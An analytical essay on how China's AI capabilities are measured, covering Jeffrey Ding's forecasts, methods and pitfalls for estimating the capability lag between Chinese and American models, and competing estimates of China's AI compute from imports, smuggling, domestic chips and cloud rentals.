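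ChinAI is much worse at showing how common a view is. It draws on those who write for the public, such as professors, bloggers and company research institutes. Officials on Party commissions and engineers busy with training runs seldom publish essays. Ding and a small circle of helpers then pick what looks interesting from what is published. ChinAI once introduced a philosopher as "the Nick Bostrom of China", after the Oxford philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence, and Ding admitted that the headline was meant to get people to read. Anyone copying the method could reduce the selection problem by choosing outlets in advance and recording what they passed over as well as what they translated.

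Ding also found that his 2018 report had given central government too much weight, because he had been new to the field and had read mostly about government policy. He said that if he rewrote it, he would look at cities and at less familiar companies such as iFlytek, a speech recognition firm. Later work has widened the evidence. GovAI published a study of Beijing policy in 2023, and Zilan Qian has used official registries, which don't depend on who chooses to write.

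### Twenty-six language models

*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), which GovAI published in April 2023, covers 26 large models that Chinese laboratories released between 2020 and 2022, chosen mainly for their number of parameters and training compute. Ding and Jenny Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia University, recorded who built and funded each model, what data and chips it used, how it did on tests, and whether its makers discussed ethics. They interviewed researchers at leading laboratories and read Chinese social media. They also applied to use the four models then open to the public, and found that access to two of them depended on the applicant's background and intended use.

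In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-sponsored laboratory, announced WuDao 2.0. English-language reports called it the largest language model ever trained, with ten times the parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3. Ding and Xiao corrected this exaggeration by reading the Chinese sources. They found that WuDao 2.0 was a family of separate models and that no paper clearly described the largest one.

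They judged that the top Chinese models were "not far behind" the best Western ones. They based this partly on the models' size, which they acknowledged had become a weaker guide after DeepMind showed in 2022 that more training data could matter as much as more parameters. They based the rest on English-language tests on which some Chinese models did well, though many of the 26 had been trained and tested only in Chinese.

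They found that a shortage of chips was already limiting model training. Alibaba had planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days but stopped after 35. Only three of the 26 models were explicitly reported to have been trained without Nvidia chips. The study gives two conflicting compute figures for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. The estimate in the text works out at about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations, as many as GPT-3 took, while the table lists 4.2 × 10²², less than a seventh of that. The study does not explain the difference, so figures in such tables are worth checking against the developers' papers before reusing them.

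Twelve of the 26 papers or announcements discussed ethics or governance, including bias, misuse and energy use, which again disproved the claim that Chinese developers ignored such issues. The state also seemed to play a much larger part than in the West. Three government-sponsored laboratories, in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen, had supplied money, computing power or staff for many of the models.

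### The assessments after DeepSeek

Ding had called the top Chinese models "not far behind", but within months he was telling American readers that on large language models "China trails years, not months". The line came from an article he had written with Xiao and Helen Toner, and he repeated it that September in his testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding 2023). DeepSeek released R1 sixteen months after the testimony. By 2026, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a gap once put at 12 to 14 months had shrunk to two or three.

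The line may have been only somewhat too strong for 2023, since American laboratories had moved ahead after ChatGPT, but it was wrong about what followed. Ding supported it with real obstacles: censorship, a lack of good Chinese training data, reliance on Western laboratories to open new lines of research, and too few advanced chips. But those obstacles could not show how long the lag would last. Ding had written in his 2018 report that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms developed anywhere, which would have been a better basis for a forecast.

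The finding about the state also fits more recent development less well. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* describes the private sector as leading the vast majority of generative AI development in China, and DeepSeek, which made R1, is an offshoot of a hedge fund. The sample of 26 models ended in 2022, when state laboratories and universities were behind many of the largest published models. It included one model from Zhipu, now Z.ai, but none from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. The sample probably gave a fair picture of those years, but Ding had already admitted once, in 2019, to overrating the government.

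The judgement on hardware has held up best. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. The claim that Chinese developers depend on American research is harder to settle. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that the White House, too, has accused mainly Chinese groups of large-scale distillation. If the accusations are right, Chinese developers continued to depend on American research even as their lag shrank.

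Ding's 2019 point about basic software is still correct but now incomplete. Asia Society reports that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Models differ from the software tools Ding counted, but developers around the world now build on both. Nobody can check Ding's claim that China had half of America's capabilities, because he never specified what a country with half the potential should be able to do, or by when.

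### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In his later work, Ding moves away from asking who has the best model. In the 2019 interview, he objected to the phrase "arms race" because it recalls Britain and France counting each other's ironclad warships, and nothing in AI is as easy to count. In his Senate testimony, he distinguished innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through the economy. He argued that diffusion is often the better predictor of long-run growth, and that observers had overrated the Soviet Union because they looked at its inventions. He limited the argument to economic competition and acknowledged that being first may matter more for military power or control of supply chains.

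Ding's evidence was that China is much better at inventing technology than at adopting it. In 2018, American firms used cloud computing at more than twice the rate of Chinese firms. In 2020 and 2021, only 29 Chinese universities employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American universities. Ding also split the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking by the World Intellectual Property Organization, into innovation and diffusion. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation and 47.2 on diffusion, while the American averages were 11.9 and 26.9. By this measure, the United States also has a diffusion deficit, of 15 places compared with China's 33. Ding sorted the indicators himself, and a difference in rank does not show how far apart two countries are.

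Some Chinese commentators hold nearly the opposite view. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* presents in English an essay whose author expects China to lag in original innovation but excel at commercial applications and at scaling tools up. The government has made diffusion its policy. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* calls the State Council's August 2025 directive the most comprehensive blueprint yet for how China will develop and deploy AI. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes how the recommendations for the new five-year plan treat AI as a general-purpose technology to embed in every sector. One could read this policy as a sign of confidence or as an admission that Ding had found a real weakness.

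However, there are reasons to doubt that a directive will be enough to bring about adoption. Guo and Xu (2026) reach a conclusion close to Ding's in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, but they base it on weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices. The figures in Ding's testimony can't settle the question, because all of his dated adoption indicators cover years before ChatGPT's release. A fair test would need recent figures for both China and the United States on how many factories, hospitals and small firms use language models in their daily work.

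## Measuring the gap between the best models

Ding's 2018 index relied on indirect measures of capability, such as phone users and chip production. Testers can now measure it more directly by giving Chinese and American models the same tasks. Their estimates of the gap still differ widely, partly because they test different skills and use different units.

Assessments of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, differed widely. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01, put it four to five months behind the US frontier in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested only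 its hacking skills and placed it well below the leading American models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The test results are compatible, but they don't support the Axios headline.

### Scores, votes and months

The simplest measure is the difference in scores on one test. In ExploitBench, for example, a model has to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and the leading American models 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Other testers can repeat such a comparison, but it covers only one skill.

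Score differences also shrink as both models approach full marks. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* averaged several older tests, rescaled so that the best result of the period counted as 100. By that average, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But in the same month OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and scores on the older tests were already too high to show much of the improvement.

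User-preference ratings come from votes. On the website Arena, people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. A formula like the one used to rate chess players turns the votes into ratings. The ratings reflect what users ask for and notice, which includes tone and layout but may not include whether a difficult proof is correct.

A capability lag expresses the gap in months. It is the easiest figure to understand, but the analyst has to decide which two models count as equal and when each one began to exist. The analyst also has to choose between two lags. As scaling01 explains, the backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which nobody can know until it happens.

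### The 2.7 per cent lead

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, put the American lead at 2.7 per cent. The figure comes from user-preference ratings. It is the best American model's 39-point lead over the best Chinese model, divided by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464.

The division is a mistake, because the rating scale has no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's Arena rating would cut the American lead to 1.6 per cent, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4 per cent, but neither change would affect the expected result of any vote. The Celsius scale has no true zero either, so a day at 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as a day at 10.

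Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. The higher-rated model's chance of winning a vote is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference. For d = 39 this gives 0.556, so voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100.

A vote this close can still hide a sizeable gap in capability. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that voters also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version, around 56 per cent of the time. Those two models are about 6 points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, and the best American models took from March to August 2025 to advance that far. A lead of 39 rating points is therefore compatible with a lag of several months.

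The 2.7 per cent gap can't be compared with the AI Index's figures for the end of 2023, which are in a different unit. The Index's 2025 edition gave American leads at that time of 17.5 percentage points on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, and 31.6 on HumanEval, a programming test. Those are differences in the share of questions that the models got right, whereas the 2.7 per cent is a ratio of ratings, so it would be wrong to report a fall "from 31.6 to 2.7". By the end of 2024, the leads on the two tests had narrowed to 0.3 and 3.7 percentage points, though the best models were already close to full marks on both.

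### How Epoch joins many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round some of these problems by combining many tests. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each test gets two numbers: its difficulty D, which is the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent, and its slope a, which determines how steeply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is

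1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 135 would score 27 per cent and a model with 145 would score 73 per cent, 46 percentage points more. Two stronger models at 160 and 170, also 10 points apart in capability, would score 98 per cent and nearly 100. The formula allows for scores being this close together near 100 per cent, so an easy test has little influence on how the index ranks the strongest models.

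A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. A model doesn't need to have taken every test, because the tests it shares with other models are enough to place it. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, a rise of about one and a half points a month. The index depends on which tests Epoch has collected, and a single number cannot show that a model is excellent at building websites and poor at hacking.

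By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI's calculations from data through December 2025. For each day, Epoch measures the gap as the time since the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within 1 point as equal.

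Later figures from Epoch AI (2026) compare open-weight models with closed ones. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by four months on average, or 8 points. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, so this gap is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for the gap between the countries. Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and the comparison groups American open-weight models with the Chinese ones.

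The fall from seven months to four does not show that China came closer in ability, because the lag also depends on how fast the best models improve. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. American models had improved slowly on this scale in between, and GPT-4o, released that same May, scored less than 3 points above GPT-4. In early 2026, a lag of only four months amounted to 8 points because the best models were improving much faster. Reports of a lag should therefore also give the score difference.

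### Working out one lag

Epoch publishes its scores, so anyone can redo the calculation. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scored 145.3, and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, so Qwen3 came seven months after the announcement and a little over three months after the release.

Both counts treat Qwen3 as o3's equal, although it scored 1.5 points lower and Epoch's rule allows a difference of only 1 point. Under that rule, the most recent leading American model that Qwen3 had matched was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 and which scored 144.0. That gives a lag of exactly four months, the same as the minimum in Epoch's series.

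The scores are estimates. Epoch's error range runs from 141.9 to 148.4 for Qwen3 and from 144.5 to 148.8 for o3, so o3 was not clearly the better model. If Qwen3's true score was at the bottom of its range, the closest American match was o1, from December 2024. If it was at the top, Qwen3 had already passed Grok 4, which xAI had released 16 days earlier.

| Where the count starts | Date | Lag on 25 July 2025 |
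|---|---|---|
| Announcement of o3 | 20 December 2024 | 7.1 months |
| Release of o3 | 16 April 2025 | 3.3 months |
| Release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, following Epoch's rule | 25 March 2025 | 4.0 months |
| Release of o1, with Qwen3 at the bottom of its error range | 17 December 2024 | 7.2 months |
| Release of Grok 4, with Qwen3 at the top of its error range | 9 July 2025 | 0.5 months |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the uncertainty, because they change Qwen3's score but not the American scores, and the errors are partly shared. When Epoch re-estimated the index in 2026 with more data, Qwen3 and o3 both rose by about half a point, and the difference between them stayed at 1.5. Even so, a lag calculated from a single pair of models can easily be wrong by a few months. Epoch's average is more reliable because it uses many models, whose errors partly cancel out.

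Enough time has now passed for the same table of scores to give a forward-looking lag as well. On the re-estimated scores, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of o3 on 1 December 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 on 27 January 2026. China therefore took between seven and a half and nine and a half months from o3's release to reach its level. In July 2025, it would have been correct to say both that China was four months behind and that catching up with o3 would take it the rest of the year.

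### The gap in 2026

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and judged it level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own report had placed it close to much newer American models. CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that the agency probably had a political agenda and that the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a steady gap. CAISI (2026) next judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, to be about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That six-month lag is two months shorter than DeepSeek's, which casts doubt on the claim that the gap is widening. The result also casts doubt on the suspicion of a political agenda, since an agency determined to make Chinese models look weak would hardly have published it.

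On hacking alone, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI found the same with 70 short tasks, but in longer simulated attacks GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them.

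The joint test of Kimi K3 followed in July. One part was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven. In ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it in 20 of 41 cases on average.

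These results are preliminary. UK AISI and CAISI based K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, so its error range is wider than the other models'. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, which normally make the models refuse hacking tasks. The comparison therefore measures what the models can do, and a customer who wanted help with an attack would find the American models less useful than their scores suggest.

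K3 did much better in the general rankings. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points in July, third in the world and only 3 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5. scaling01 estimated K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months using that index, and at 4.4 to 5.3 months using an estimated ECI score of 155.5. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. Short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which the model uses software tools over many steps, make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch uses, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged K3 at least four months behind and probably six.

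K3's fall to ninth place by September exaggerates its decline, because ranks don't show how far apart the models' scores are. In July, 3 points separated first place from third, and an American company can push a Chinese model down several places in a day by releasing several models at once. A reader who checked the ranking only once would have thought that China had caught up if they looked in July, or that it was collapsing if they looked in September.

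In the latest figures, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. This 18-point gap is not directly comparable with the earlier 3-point gap, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the meantime, and the newer Kimi scored 10 points less than its predecessor had in July. The lead also depends on how much computing each model may use per question. Fable 5.2 scores 65 at the maximum setting, but one setting lower it ties with its American rivals at 62, as Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

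Measuring the gap as a time lag avoids part of this problem if the analyst takes all the scores from the same version of the index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to reach scores that closed models already had. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind, so China was ahead among open-weight models.

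The lag is longer in some skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed models in cybersecurity on 16 October, and in September open-weight models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. A lagging model can still do harm. The same page reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

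The size of the gap in late 2026 therefore depends on the ability being measured. Three months is a reasonable estimate for everyday usefulness, and six or seven months for hacking. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts rented chips and American companies make distillation harder.

### What makes the gap look smaller or larger

Tuning models to tests probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. A developer can train a model on problems that resemble a public test, or on the test's own questions if they have leaked. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public tests with eight whose questions are secret. Open-weight models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten on the secret ones. Tuning is the obvious explanation, though the secret tests may also cover skills at which these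 models are weaker. American companies tune their models too, so tuning distorts the comparison only to the extent that Chinese companies do more of it.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 tests. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the tests involved images or work as an agent, and none covered hacking or very long documents.

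Distillation is harder to classify. A distilled model has the abilities it shows in a fair test, so the measured gap is correct, but it might widen if American companies cut off access. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not enough to make up for having a tenth as much as its rivals. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate what the American lead would be without distillation.

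Ho also compares R1 with the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere, which would add to the tuning problem.

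Published estimates of the lag usually count only released models. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April and released Fable 5, which scores about the same, to the public in June. Extending the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to reach that level around 7 March 2027. If that is right, the lag will be nine months from the release of Fable 5, 11 from the announcement of Mythos Preview and more than 12 from the day Anthropic's staff got it. Chinese companies may be holding models back as well, but scaling01 thinks American laboratories test for safety much more thoroughly before a release, which could hide another month of their lead.

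Other choices make the gap look larger. AISI thinks it slightly underestimates open-weight models because it did not adapt its set-up to get the most out of them. Most comparisons also ignore price. One full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was clearly the weakest of these, but a user could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Someone with a fixed budget might therefore find the Chinese models closer to the frontier than the lags suggest.

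The measured gap can be larger or smaller depending on how recently a Chinese model came out. Suppose China produces a new leading model every six months, and each is four months behind on the day it appears. The lag then grows by a day each day, reaches ten months just before the next release, and drops back to four, even though the two countries' relative pace hasn't changed. Its average is seven months. Journalists tend to write about the gap just after a strong Chinese model comes out, when the gap is smallest. An average over all days, like Epoch's, avoids this bias.

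Short-term changes like this also make poor forecasts. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index to reach zero on that date. Across a broader set of 18 tests, Dborin had found that the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's count was 93 days.

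## Estimating how much computing power China has

A country that trails by only a few months in capability may still lack the chips to keep up. No public record shows how many chips China has. Smugglers don't disclose their shipments, and the four big American cloud companies wouldn't tell the analyst Aqib Zakaria what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms. Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk in April 2026, estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It is a good place to start because it shows every number in the sum. China has added chips since then. The Institute for Progress put the figure for 2026 at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

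An H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Analysts convert other chips by dividing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Nvidia's H20 runs at 15 per cent of the H100's speed, so it counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents.

### Adding up the chips

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' public accounts |
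| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Court cases, press reports, simulation |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports, shipment estimates |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Tenders, press reports, simulation |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose accounts show roughly what they sold to China. Before the export controls of October 2022, Chinese buyers bought about 198,000 A100s, then Nvidia's leading chip, though that number is fairly uncertain because Nvidia sold the same chip all over the world. Later sales are easier to trace because Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 specifically for China. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025, but these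 add only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic total. Zakaria used Epoch AI's data to count about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives similar numbers, 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 chips, but they are slow and add only 70,500 H100-equivalents. Some of the chips counted as domestic contain foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

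For smuggling in 2024, Zakaria used an estimate of 140,000 chips from the think tank CNAS and counted each as one H100. For 2025, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation, a method for calculating with uncertain numbers. For example, the simulation in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which builds on the same CNAS work, assumes that between 38 and 150 vendors sold smuggled chips in China in 2024, and that each handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. A computer picks a value from each range, choosing likelier values more often, and multiplies them. One try might give 60 vendors with 1,500 chips each, or 90,000 chips, and the next 120 vendors with 4,000 each, or 480,000. Zakaria's program repeated its calculation 200,000 times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range is what remains after dropping the lowest and highest 5 per cent.

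If the analyst guesses twice as many vendors as there are, the answer will also be twice as high as it should be. The program's 200,000 tries can't correct this, because they add no new evidence.

A single court case raised Zakaria's estimate by 30 per cent. On 19 March 2026 the American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, and two colleagues. They allegedly diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China through Taiwan and south-east Asia, using false documents and dummy equipment to get past audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Before the news, Zakaria's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. Zakaria then raised the lower limit for smuggling, and the median rose to 312,000. If the allegations are true, the added chips were already in China when the first estimate was made.

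Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of the estimate. Zakaria listed the foreign data centres that Chinese companies are known or thought to use, above all a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, and the American company Oracle. Zakaria gave each a range, then applied a multiplier to account for clusters that nobody has reported. There is little evidence for any particular value of that multiplier.

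The range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is probably too wide for a 90% range. Its ends are the sums of the four terms' low ends and high ends. For the total to be as low as 1.8 million, all four terms would have to be near their low ends together, which is far less likely than one in twenty if their errors are unrelated. Treating the errors as independent (squaring each term's distance from its central value, adding the squares and taking the root) gives roughly 2.2 to 4 million. But the wider range is safer to use, because it leaves room for errors that none of the four terms account for. For example, Zakaria did not subtract chips that have burnt out.

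Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Chinese companies had access to about 14 per cent of it, or 9 per cent without the rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and Chinese production data to reach a similar figure, estimating that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China. The 14 per cent share is the better guide to what Chinese companies can use, and the 9 per cent share is the better guide to what has got through the controls on shipments.

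### A second count, from the work the chips do

The next day, in the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino took the opposite approach, estimating how much work Chinese AI does and inferring how many chips that takes. Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million, though the two analysts had not compared numbers beforehand.

Corvino first estimated that inference, the running of finished models to answer requests, requires the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running constantly. Business customers account for about 50,000 of these, a figure Corvino reached by estimating American business use, partly from an OpenAI report, and assuming that China has 40 per cent as much. The roughly 300 million people who occasionally send a short query account for only about 1,000. Corvino assigned 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial uses, and trusts this figure least. Because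 chips are idle at night and between requests, Corvino assumed that they work 55 per cent of the time, which raises the total to 237,000 / 0.55 = 431,000 chips.

The estimate for training starts with DeepSeek V3, whose maker reported using 2.788 million H800 chip-hours to train it. Corvino raised this figure by half, suspecting that Chinese laboratories understate their use. Estimates for about 20 organisations, including failed runs and experiments, add up to 298 million chip-hours a year. A chip that trains models for four months of the year at 80 per cent utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so this much training would require about 128,000 chips.

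Inference and training together need about 558,000 H100-equivalents. Corvino divided this by 20 per cent, the assumed share of China's AI chips in use at any given moment, and got 2.8 million. Assuming 10 per cent would have given 5.6 million, and 30 per cent would have given 1.9 million. Four-fifths of the chips in the final estimate are therefore included only because Corvino assumed that this share of China's chips is idle.

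Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at night or between training runs. Inference occupies 237,000 chips and training, averaged over the year, about 34,000. If a fifth of all chips are working at a given moment, the total should be 271,000 / 0.2, or about 1.4 million. Corvino's 2.8 million is right only if the 20 per cent is the share of chips in service, whether busy or not. But then four in five Chinese chips would be in transit, in storage or waiting to be connected, which is hard to believe when the industry is paying smugglers for more chips.

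So the agreement between the two counts is weak evidence that either is right. Estimates this uncertain would normally differ by a million or so even if both methods were sound, so a match within a few per cent is mostly luck. Corvino acknowledges that both may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel. The demand-side count still makes some totals unlikely. A total of 300,000 would be too small for the work that Chinese companies visibly do, and 20 million would leave nearly all the chips idle.

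### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. One starts from chips that disappeared from the legal trade. Indictments and press investigations allege that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s disappeared this way. Almost nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, one involving Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to the press report Epoch relies on, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so went to China.

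Epoch discounted the allegations for errors and then scaled them up to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators detect a quarter of smuggled chips, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, 100,000 detected chips would mean 400,000 smuggled in all. The total would be a million if investigators detect only a tenth, and 125,000 if they detect four-fifths. This assumption adds more uncertainty to the smuggling estimate than anything else does.

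The other method multiplies the number of vendors inside China, where selling these chips is legal, by the sales per vendor. It gives about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the method based on missing chips. Epoch combined the two into a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined range starts higher than either of the separate ones, which start at 180,000 and 230,000. Averaging two estimates narrows the range if their errors are independent, but these share several cases and rely on much of the same reporting, so the lower end should perhaps be nearer 200,000.

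Replacing Zakaria's 452,000 with Epoch's 660,000 raises China's total by 7 per cent, from 2.84 million to 3.05 million. Adding the low ends together and the high ends together, as Zakaria did, gives a range of 1.8 to 5.1 million. Much of the disagreement arises because Epoch thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, the generation after the H100, and one Blackwell B200 is worth about two and a half H100s. Epoch describes its 660,000 as roughly a third of China's compute, but it is 22 per cent of the new total because Epoch leaves out rented chips. The two counts therefore disagree far less than those shares suggest.

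Customs records provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone.

### Rented chips

Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud provider, and Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in south-east Asian data centres, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Tencent's deal alone covers about 37,500 H100-equivalents of computing power.

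King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents a total of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents of US compute through the cloud. The low end counts only rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The high end starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what the American frontier laboratories use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers reduces this to 9 million.

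The high end is therefore everything that anyone could rent, and China could be using all of it only if nobody outside China rented any. King thinks the true number is probably around 670,000, if the reports are accurate. With that figure in Zakaria's sum, China's total falls to 2.5 million, and with 9 million it rises to 10.8 million. The middle of King's range, unlike the middle of Zakaria's, should not be taken as the best guess.

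### Official totals and the missing precision

The Chinese government publishes its own totals in exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), officials at a 2025 conference put the country's AI computing power at 788 exaflops in June of that year, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, but the figure as quoted doesn't specify the arithmetic precision.

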